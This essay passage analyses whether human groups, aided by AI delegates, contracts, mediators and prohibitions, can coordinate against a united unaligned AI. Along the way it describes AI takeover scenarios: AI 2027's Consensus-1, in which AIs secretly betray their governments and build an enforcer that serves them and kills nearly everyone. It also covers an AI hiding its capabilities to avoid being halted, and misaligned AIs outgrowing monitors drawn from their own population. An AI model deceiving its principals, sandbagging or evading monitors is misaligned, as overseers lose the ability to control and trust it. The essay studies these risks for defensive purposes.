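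The power to forbid things can also hurt minorities. Forethought warns that a majority might ban activities that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A member with a veto might also demand something in return for not using it. Members could reduce both problems by listing the forbidden uses before they join, when nobody knows whose plans the list will affect most. But people who do not yet know what they want will list too little or too much.

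Delay does the most harm while the coalition is still competing. If its resources normally grow by 5% a year but it loses one year's growth in every five to deadlock, it will be half the size of an equally matched rival after about 71 years. A dispute over the final use of the resources does less damage, since the pool can keep growing while the members argue. Vetoes therefore do less harm if they apply to how members use the resources rather than how the coalition gathers them. A trusted party can also break a deadlock, for example by ruling on whether a plan counts as a forbidden use. But the members then depend on that party's honesty and judgement, which brings back some of the agency problems that pooling was meant to avoid.

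### Harmful uses and threats

People also care how others use their shares, which the example has so far ignored. In the pool of 100 equal members, each would have one unit apart and ten units from pooling. Suppose one member plans to use his resources in a way that a second member considers ten times as bad as her own use is good, and she is indifferent to what the rest do. If everyone stays separate, she gets 1 from her own unit and loses 10 because of his, for a total of −9. Pooling and dividing the resources makes both effects ten times larger, for a total of −90. Drawing lots for the pool gives her the same expected result. The coalition is worth forming for her only if it has a rule against the harmful use, in which case her total is 10.

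A member might also threaten harm to win concessions. Forethought's example is a person who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, people could lose most of the value of the future even if others spent only a small share of all resources on carrying out threats. People with scruples may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

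Kaczmarek and colleagues' bargaining model leaves out threats, because if the representatives fail to agree, each spends its money as its theory recommends. Real people could lie about what they would do without a deal. Ord sees a milder form of this problem in moral trade. Someone who is indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay them to stop, and even an honest person may not know what they would otherwise have done. Ord thinks this could reduce the gains from moral trade but not make trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that encouraged bad behaviour. That answer is less reassuring about threats, because the other side may still carry out a threat if someone refuses to pay. Forethought also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

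Christiano acknowledges that many of these procedures work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust one another to behave decently. People with similar preferences lose less when someone else wins a lottery. If a person with a linear valuation considers the other members' plans 80% as good as their own, a lottery among 100 people is worth about 0.8 to them instead of 0.01. Trust matters more for people who want very different things, since they often have the most to gain from trade.

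These conditions are easier to meet because humanity does not need a single pool. People could join a pool whose members and rules they trusted, and each pool could exclude anyone who made threats. But the excluded people would keep their resources and could form their own pool, so the trustworthy pools would still have to bargain with them or find a way to restrain them.

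## Binding agreements negotiated by AI delegates

People who don't trust one another enough to pool their resources can still make deals. Each person can keep an AI assistant that serves only them and send it to negotiate with other people's assistants. If these delegates can find good deals and make them binding, humans could act together almost as effectively as copies of one AI while still wanting different things, and premise 5 would be false.

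A deal can fail because the parties never agree on terms, which is a bargaining failure, or because someone later breaks the terms, which is an enforcement failure. In online discussions of merging, some participants expect that AI will make enforcement fairly easy but that bargaining will stay hard, partly because nobody has found a precise way to distinguish bargaining from extortion.

### A good deal that nobody can enforce

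In Dai's war example, countries A and B would each save $1 trillion by rolling a die instead of fighting. But if A can still attack after losing the roll, B's risk of being taken over rises from 90% to 99%.

Suppose B values its independence at $20 trillion. If it fights from the start, it can expect $1 trillion, which is a 10% chance of $20 trillion minus the cost of the war. An enforceable roll would be worth $2 trillion to B, but an unenforceable one is worth only $0.1 trillion. Without enforcement, B does better to fight at once, and both countries lose money that an enforceable roll would have saved.

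Changing the terms doesn't solve the problem. Dai pointed out that if B surrendered in exchange for compensation for its lost 10% chance, A would then control B and could take the compensation back. He saw a milder version of this problem in academia, where institutions can easily enforce a rule that rewards people for publishing papers, but not one that rewards them for working on the most important questions. AI that could judge importance reliably might make the second rule enforceable, so better enforcement could also widen the range of deals worth proposing.

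### Delegates that read each other's code

Unlike human negotiators, software delegates can read each other's programs before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. As before, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Both sides submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

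The two programs match, so both cooperate. A player who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and nobody punishes them afterwards.

Tennenholtz also proved that, for any number of players, suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. Many of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, for averages of 1.5 and 4 points respectively. If each program defects whenever it detects a change in the other, neither player can gain by changing their program. Readable code can therefore enforce almost any deal, but it does not help the players choose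 which one.

The matching rule is also fragile. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs, even if they work the same way. The rule therefore suits copies of one AI, which match automatically, much better than assistants from rival companies.

Barasz and colleagues replaced the matching test with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable in that system, then the system can also prove the statement itself.

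If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will then cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication is itself provable in the formal system, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable too. Both programs find that proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could take 5 points by defecting. To avoid this, a stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided its logic proves only true statements.

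In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler repair that needs no proofs. The program cooperates with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and the others copy it. Against an opponent that always defects, the program averages 0.95 points instead of 1 because it still cooperates 5% of the time.

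These methods have worked less well on arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Proofs about an opponent's behaviour have worked only for agents written in a special logical language. Neural networks are harder still, because nobody can reliably predict a model's choices by inspecting its weights.

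### Language models as readers

A delegate built on a neural network could write a short program to act for it in a particular deal, so the other side would have to read only that program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code.

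The people who wrote those strategies for research were not trying to fool a reader. In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They revised their programs over ten rounds, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents where this helped. These agents tried feints and looked for weaknesses to exploit, but did not score much higher than their opponents. This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one 2025 model playing against itself, and a much stronger deceiver might do better against a weaker reader.

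Glass used strategies written in ordinary language. In each round, a language model applied one player's strategy after reading the other's, and either split a sum of money equally or kept all of it for the first player. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself. All seven conditional strategies, which took account of the other player's text, outscored the one that always split the money and the one that always kept it. The strategy that always kept the money received a share only from the one that always split it.

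Although the seven conditional strategies could read each other, one player still kept everything in 7 of their 49 decisions. The "cooperation coalition" strategy refused to share with players that were kind to exploiters, while the "chivalry" strategy refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional giver. Each therefore took from the other, although both were meant to protect cooperation. Assistants may likewise understand one another perfectly and still disagree about whom to punish.

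The game also enforced players' strategies automatically, because the language model applied whatever text a player had published. A real delegate, however, could publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards. Verifying afterwards is easier to arrange than inspecting in advance, but it deters cheating only if the cheater can still lose something later.

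### Contracts and mediators

Enforcement can also come from outside the delegates. A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan in advance and acts for anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone, so no player who delegates risks being the only cooperator. A contract instead changes the payoffs. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2.5 points, both end up with 2.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

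*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation. It tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games with two or three players. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every player proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied to the game.

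The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column is an estimate of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Even mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own history only | 32% | Not calculated |
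| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all the arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences in their results come from how well the models used them. The weakest model, GPT-4o, lowered the results for contracts and mediators. Switching to better models raised cooperation under contracts but lowered it when there was no arrangement. More capable selfish delegates may therefore cooperate more than weaker ones when someone enforces their deals, but less when nobody does.

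If we put these numbers into the earlier coalition model, with 99 human groups each losing a fifth of its output to failed deals, the unaligned AI's share of influence rises only from 1% to about 1.25%. Delegates therefore don't have to bargain perfectly to match a small united rival. But each of those groups would contain about 80 million people, whereas the experiment had two or three players, simple choices and automatic enforcement.

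### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

Enforceable deals still require the parties to agree on terms, which is difficult if each expects to win without a deal. In the game of Chicken, each side wants to hold firm while the other gives way. Suppose the winner gets 5 and the loser gets 1, both get 3 if both give way, and both get −9 if neither does. A coin toss to decide who gives way is worth 3 to each side. If each side is confident that the other will give way, each expects 5 and will refuse the toss.

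Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to get around such disagreements. The principals change their delegates' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off than they would have by default, however the delegates would have played. The principals don't have to agree on what the default result would have been.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second side can also concede completely, which gives the first side 8 and the second side nothing. The second side would never choose this without an agreement, because giving way is always better for it. But the two principals can sign a binding agreement to use this option and share the gains. Their delegates still choose between holding firm and giving way, but only symbolically, and the agreement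 turns their choices into the payoffs in the last column.

| Delegates' choices | Default payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First holds firm, second gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First gives way, second holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first delegate holds firm and the second gives way, the second side concedes completely and the first gives it 3 of the 8 points. If both hold firm, the sides draw lots and actually clash only five times in twelve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates have the same reasons to hold firm or give way as before. If they play as they would have by default, neither side can lose from the agreement.

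Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such agreements are possible in more situations if the parties can pay each other or an outsider. In the version of Chicken without the extra option, the two sides could agree never to actually clash. Whenever both delegates held firm, the sides would instead give way and together pay an investor 24 points, leaving each with −9, the same as after a clash. An investor who expected this to happen one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a point in advance for the contract, and the two sides could share that payment. Each side would still lose as much as before when both delegates held firm, but nothing would be destroyed. This works only if a payment can replace the loss, which excludes deaths in a war.

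*Safe Pareto improvements* can also be backup clauses in delegates' programs, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls "renegotiation". If the delegates' default programs would clash, the programs with these clauses switch to an outcome that is better for both. A regulator could use similar reasoning to choose rules for other people. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes how one game can be better than another for all the players even when nobody can predict how they will play either game.

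The method reduces the bargaining problem but does not remove it. A game may allow several safe improvements that favour different players, who then have to agree on one. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made improvements more common but also tended to make this choice harder. The method also depends on delegates treating the new game like the old one. If a delegate held firm more often because a clash had become less harmful, its principal could end up worse off.

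### Jointly built enforcers

Rival powers may have no court or mediator that both trust, but they could build one together. This is a smaller step than a full merger because the new system would only have to enforce a treaty. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, includes such a system, called Consensus-1, in both of its endings.

In one ending, the American AI is aligned with its principals and the Chinese AI is not. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree on a division, then design an AI called Consensus-1 to put the treaty above any later orders or retraining, along with chips that can run nothing else. America and China replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out midway. Neither country has to find every old chip, because once most chips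 on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone trying to break the treaty would first have to win a civil war.

The Chinese government believes it has signed an ordinary peace treaty, but the treaty's enforcer also upholds the secret deal. When mass protests break out about two years later, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the government falls. The enforcement works as designed, but it serves the AI that negotiated the deal rather than the people that AI represented.

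In the other ending, both national AIs are unaligned. They tell their governments that Consensus-1 will have the goal of helping both countries flourish, but they build it to pursue a compromise between their own goals. Inspectors confirm that the old chips are gone and that the new ones run the agreed system, but these checks don't reveal the system's goals. Consensus-1 waits until it faces little risk and then kills nearly everyone.

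The Consensus-1 scenario assumes that the AIs could build a reliable enforcer, so it is not evidence that coordination will be easy for superintelligent AI, though a reader of Carlsmith's talk cited it as a reason to expect this. It does describe in detail how a shared enforcer could help an unaligned minority. If every major power relied on the same enforcer, unaligned AI would have to corrupt only that system, rather than defeat or deceive many separate human institutions.

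People could lower this risk by giving an enforcer a narrow job, such as releasing a deposit when agreed sensors show that a factory has closed. Each side could inspect such a simple program much more thoroughly than a superhuman AI. But a narrow enforcer can handle only breaches that its designers foresaw, and a treaty on AI or weapons would probably require judgement.

### One provider for many firms

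Dai has also suggested that companies could buy coordination as a service from a provider whose AI coordinates all its customers. The provider would not need to own the companies or make them share a goal. Its AI would already be running their warehouses and negotiating their purchases, so it would know their real costs and could arrange deals that negotiators who hide their costs from each other would miss. In the earlier trading example, the best procedure for two self-interested traders achieves 84% of the possible gains, whereas an intermediary that knew both valuations could achieve all of them.

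Larger providers could offer more potential partners, which would attract more clients. One network might eventually coordinate much of the economy, and its clients would get many of the benefits of size that Dai expected from a single giant company. Christiano objected to the production web on the grounds that separate firms have no reason to share what they know. That objection would be weaker here, because clients would share information only with the provider.

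But clients would have to trust the provider not to favour larger customers or sell their secrets. If it coordinated prices among competing clients, it would be running a cartel at their customers' expense. All the clients would also be using the same AI, so if it turned out to be unaligned, thousands of firms would already be working together under its direction.

### Bargaining by millions of personal agents

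People could bargain directly on a much larger scale if each had a personal agent. Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle many disputes over harmful side effects by paying one another, as long as bargaining is cheap. Bargaining among thousands of people rarely is. Suppose night flights earn an airline $300,000 a year and cost 100,000 residents $5 each in lost sleep. The residents could pay the airline $4 each to stop the flights, and both sides would gain. If negotiating costs each resident $20 worth of time, they won't try. If an agent could negotiate for each resident for ten cents, the deal would be worthwhile.

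Even when negotiation is easy, people can still leave the payment to others. Tennenholtz's programs are one solution, since each agent could offer to pay only if all the others made the same offer. A single refusal would then cancel the deal, so nobody could enjoy the quiet without paying. However, if even one agent in 10,000 malfunctioned or refused, the residents would almost never reach a deal. If the deal needed only 99% of the residents, one person could usually refuse without affecting it, and people would again be tempted to leave the payment to others.

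Some residents also sleep through the noise and should not have to pay, but only they know who they are. Mailath and Postlewaite studied this problem, and faster agents do not solve it. A city could require everyone to contribute, as governments already do. It could also use personal agents to collect more accurate information about what people want, which would improve government without replacing it.

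AI can also help people find terms they accept. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that mediates discussions. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement meant to express their common ground. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

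People give up very little by agreeing on a statement, so this is weak evidence about deals that require concessions. Experiments such as *Choose Your Agent* and the VUB study, in which agents act on people's behalf, have had mixed results.

### The danger of committing first

Delegates that can bind themselves can also make threats. In Chicken, a delegate that publicly commits to holding firm gets 5 if the other side has not yet committed, because giving way is then the other side's best response. If both commit before either sees the other's move, both get −9.

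Suppose both sides would give way if neither had committed. Committing is then better than waiting as long as the chance that the other side has already committed is below one in six. If each side commits with exactly that probability, they clash in about one dispute in 36, or about 28 in a thousand. Copies of an AI that share an impersonal goal would have no reason to make such commitments against one another.

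Readable code can make this worse. If a delegate always concedes when it reads a program that won't back down, people have a reason to write such programs. The delegate could refuse to concede to commitments made only to exploit it, but it would then need to distinguish extortion from a firm position that its opponent really holds. AI delegates could also act so fast that they commit to a conflict before their principals notice the dispute. A safe improvement agreed beforehand would reduce the losses from a clash, as in the example where each side loses 2 instead of 9, but the principals would have to sign it before either of them committed.

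### Leaving the design to aligned AI

People may not have to solve these problems themselves. In the debate over Critch's production web, one participant replied that if each AI is aligned with its own principal, people can ask their AIs to design better ways to cooperate. Even assistants that began as poor cooperators would have a reason to improve themselves if they thought others might do the same. For example, an assistant that always defects loses nothing by becoming a PrudentBot if all its peers keep defecting. It gains 2 points in each game with a peer that has made the same change.

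This is a strong reply to the claim that people must invent new institutions before they can safely build aligned AI, but a weaker one to the worry that the institutions will arrive too late. Critch expected that those who ignored human values could gain a large advantage early, and a treaty signed after that would have to reflect the new balance of power. Principals would also disagree about which institution to adopt, and so would the assistants representing them, because different voting rules or starting points for negotiation favour different people.

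Human groups could copy many of the tools that unaligned AIs used to bind one another, such as tamper-evident chips and shared enforcers, because these tools work for almost any goal. Human groups would find it harder to approve agreements as quickly. Two unaligned AIs could adopt one as soon as they had checked it, while a government might take years to ratify a treaty that its AI assistants had drafted in a day.

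## Stopping a united minority instead of copying it

People may not need to act together as efficiently as copies of one AI. Christiano points out that a coalition with most of the world's resources doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. For example, the coalition could shut down every unaligned system it found. If this works, premise 5 is false, however badly humans coordinate on everything else.

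### One prohibition instead of a common plan

To stop an unaligned AI, the members of each human group only have to agree on what nobody may do, whereas to copy it they would have to agree on how to gather resources, who may use them and how to change the plan later. For example, a monastery and a mining company may want opposite things from the next thousand years, but neither wants a universe full of paperclips. They can work to prevent that without trusting each other with a common fund or agreeing on long-term goals.

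Countries with little else in common have agreed on prohibitions before. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But industry soon found substitutes, so countries gave up little. A ban on unaligned AI would require a much larger sacrifice if nobody could reliably tell unaligned systems from aligned ones, because people would have to give up useful systems as well.

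A large majority can also stop an attack even if its defence is inefficient. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, the AI controls 1 of them, and it takes d units to stop each unit that the AI puts into an attack. The majority then needs at most d of its 99 units. If defence takes the same resources as attack, that is about 1% of what the majority owns, or about 10% if it wastes nine tenths of what it puts into defence. The majority runs out only if defence takes more than 99 times the resources of the attack.

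This arithmetic applies only to an open contest. People can't stop a system they don't know about, and a successful surprise attack could make their greater resources useless.

### Who pays for the defence

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to get things that all their members want. Each member that contributes uses its own money or effort, but everyone shares the benefit, including those who contributed nothing.

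Suppose 100 equal human groups face an unaligned AI, and each unit a group spends on defence prevents 5 units of loss, spread evenly among all the groups. If every group spends one unit, each avoids a loss of 5. But a group that spends nothing while the other 99 spend one unit each still avoids a loss of 4.95. Spending its own unit would save it only another 0.05, so each group does better by leaving the defence to the others.

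Copies of an AI with an impersonal goal don't have this problem, because each would count all 5 units as its own gain.

Olson also saw that a group does better if one member has a large enough stake. A country that held 25% of everything at risk would save 1.25 units for each unit it spent, so it would pay for some defence even if nobody else did. But if further spending prevents less and less loss, the country would stop once an extra unit prevented less than 4 units of loss, although humanity as a whole would gain from continuing until an extra unit prevented less than 1. Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO in the 1960s, where larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

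Some defences depend on the least reliable member instead of on total spending. Suppose 30 countries have enough computing power to run a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it out. The chance that all 30 succeed is about 21%. A large country can't fix this by spending more at home, so it would have to pay or pressure the others.

Olson's remedies were compulsion and benefits that only contributors receive. A defensive alliance could, for example, share its best security software only with countries that enforce the ban. Countries could also sign a treaty under which each contributes only if the others do, provided someone can enforce it. These remedies also need some coordination, but much less than a common plan for the future.

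### Small armies among divided neighbours

The European conquests of the sixteenth century provide a rough test, because small forces faced much larger populations that could have stopped them. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he presents the cases as suggestive evidence about AI rather than proof.

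Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, then had to leave to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the final assault of 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so only about 1% of his side was Spanish.

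Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and at the end of a civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his escort and captured him. The Spaniards later fought a civil war among themselves and did not complete their control until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He also fought Portuguese traitors and took the port of Malacca against the orders of a rival commander.

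A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that disease mattered more than technology or cunning, and cited books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his successor, and their deaths set off the civil war. The commenter added that people in Africa had immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans didn't conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said that his overall opinion had not changed.

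Disease does not fully explain these conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had already entered the capital and seized the emperor, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he took ports rather than empires, so his case is weaker evidence that a small force can conquer a large population.

Historians have also given local allies a much larger role than older accounts did. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall ranked disease and native disunity above Spanish steel as causes of the conquest. Ross Hassig has described the fall of the Aztecs as largely a war among Mexican states, in which the city of Tlaxcala used the Spaniards against an old enemy. Tlaxcala's leaders would have had trouble joining a ban on Spanish conquest, because the Aztecs were the threat they knew. The Spaniards later broke their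 treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

Kokotajlo found it astonishing that the conquistadors won while fighting one another. He suggested that they were "presumably" united in the ways that mattered, but he didn't say what those ways were, and without an independent test that answer could explain any victory. The cases show more directly that the winners did not need to be united, at least when their opponents were divided. This weakens premises 1 and 2 as explanations of how humans might lose, but it makes premise 5 more worrying, because humans could fail to stop a group of unaligned AIs even if those AIs were rivals.

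Some expeditions also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took several hundred men to Florida in 1528, and nearly all of them died. Kokotajlo argued that three such successes from one small region could hardly be a coincidence, but their shared origin also means they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and all three conquerors came from neighbouring countries with similar weapons and ships.

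Kokotajlo's AI scenario resembles the war in Mexico more than a war between humans and robots. One human faction, with AI advisers, defeats the others, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. People who joined that faction would have seen their human rivals as the greater danger.

### What defence against AI might require

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that good AGIs could protect people from bad ones in many situations. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. They may also have to stop anyone from building bad AGIs in the first place. Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies to solve these problems.

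Byrnes considers more extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible. A non-corrigible defender could act without waiting for its principals to agree, which would solve the disunity problem, but people could not correct it if it turned out to be less friendly than they thought. Someone would have to pay for the other two measures and enforce them worldwide, so they face Olson's problem.

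Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, in a passage that Max Ra quotes in a comment, lists advantages that out-of-control AGIs would have over good ones. The out-of-control AGIs could steal, lie, and cause wars or pandemics, and they would not have to coordinate people with different interests. Unity is only one of these advantages, so even a perfectly united human majority would have to defend itself against methods it was unwilling to use.

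Carlsmith is concerned with a competitor that nobody can bargain with because it has "locust-like" values and wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even a paperclip maximiser would consider a waste. If ships normally travel at half the speed of light, going 1% faster would get the competitor to a galaxy a billion light years away about 20 million years earlier. Other groups could agree to travel slowly and save resources, but the competitor would gain nothing by joining them.

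Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on such competition, despite the risks. The main risk is that enforcement may require a frightening degree of central control. An authority able to find and stop every locust could also stop anyone else, so the majority would need to agree on who ran it and how to limit its power, which is harder than agreeing to prohibit locusts.

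How much central control people need depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A reader of Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space. In that case each group could guard its own territory, and locusts would take only what nobody had claimed. The same reader worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the basic state of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, people would need police everywhere, even if their borders were easy to defend.

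On Earth, too, defenders have to protect many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that strong defensive AI could reduce the need for global coordination. It also gives reasons to expect unaligned AIs to act before they are strong enough to win. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to none, and another may overestimate its abilities. Failed attempts would show people the threat while they could still stop it, which could make a common defence easier to organise.

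Other people expect the variety of AI systems to provide much of the defence. A commenter discussing *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, argued that one AI could take control only if it was better than the vast majority of humans and other AIs. The commenter thought this extremely unlikely, because specialised systems would be better at particular tasks. If AIs have different goals, each also has a reason to stop any other from taking everything.

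But rivals that would resist domination by one another may still agree to divide what belongs to someone else. European powers competed with each other in the nineteenth century, yet at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa. A single system can also run many specialised copies, so gains from specialisation do not require systems with different goals.

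### Rival AIs and the price of human help

Rivalry among AIs could help people even if none of the AIs cared about them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The AI produces its full output only if it leaves humans enough resources to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise, it produces only a fraction θ of that output.

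Suppose θ is 0.6. An AI that kept everything and worked alone would produce 60 instead of 100, so it would give humans up to 40% of the resources in exchange for their help. A single AI with enough bargaining power would offer much less, perhaps only the minimum that keeps people working. If two AIs compete for human help and humans can work with only one, they will outbid each other until the offer reaches 40%, where the winner does no better than the loser.

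The table below shows the share that humans would get for several values of θ. It assumes that humans need 5% to keep working and would be even worse off without a deal.

| AI's output without human help (θ) | One AI that bargains hard | Rival AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of full output | 5% | 80% |
| 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Humans would then lose the gains from rivalry between AIs and get the shares in the middle column. If the first powerful systems are all alike, as Hubinger expects, this could happen even if many companies sell AI. Even rivalry would protect humans only temporarily, because AIs that no longer need people have no reason to bid for their help.

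Humans can also undercut one another. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, it can buy from whichever asks for the least, and Mohseni shows that each group then gets no more than it would without a deal. The same problem would undermine a blockade, because a country that refuses to sell chips or electricity to an unaligned AI achieves little if its neighbour sells them instead.

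A small coalition that controls an essential input, such as advanced chips, could avoid this problem without help from the rest of humanity. It would have few members, each with a large stake, which makes Olson's problem easier to solve. In one of Mohseni's examples, however, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else becomes vulnerable much earlier. People outside the coalition would then depend on how its members treated them.

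In Mohseni's model, humans' second source of leverage is the damage they can do to the AI if bargaining fails. Suppose the AI no longer needs people, and people need 10% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If they can destroy 30% of what the AI could produce, it may leave them enough. If its productivity then grows tenfold while the amount they can destroy stays the same, they can threaten only 3% of what it could produce, which is not enough. A majority that means to stop an unaligned AI therefore has to act before the AI's productivity grows too far.

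People may not know when that deadline is. Mohseni shows that a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities if it expects humans to halt any AI that seems too capable. Mohseni recommends setting up commitments on future terms while humans can still stop the transition to more independent AI.

People might also use AIs to police other AIs. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 20% of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so misaligned AIs would grow faster without monitoring. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80% of their resources, misaligned AIs lose an average of 40% of their resources and die out. But if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor, they catch a smaller share as misalignment spreads, and misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than half of the population. If the monitors initially catch only 30%, that threshold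 falls to about 17%.

Christiano's 1% would die out in both cases, which is encouraging for human defence. But the result depends on most monitors being aligned, and monitors that are copies of one model could all fail together. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

### International agreement in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed more easily on promoting AI than on restraining it. In September 2026, the G20 published *The AI Prosperity Compact*, a statement about industry and growth. A companion list of objectives (G20, 2026) relies on voluntary support from companies and research institutions. The members also backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, although TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that major differences over oversight and safety remained.

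China and Russia both supported that approach, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). But that same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. A country that sees a prohibition as a rival's bid for power will resist it even if it also fears unaligned AI.

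Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

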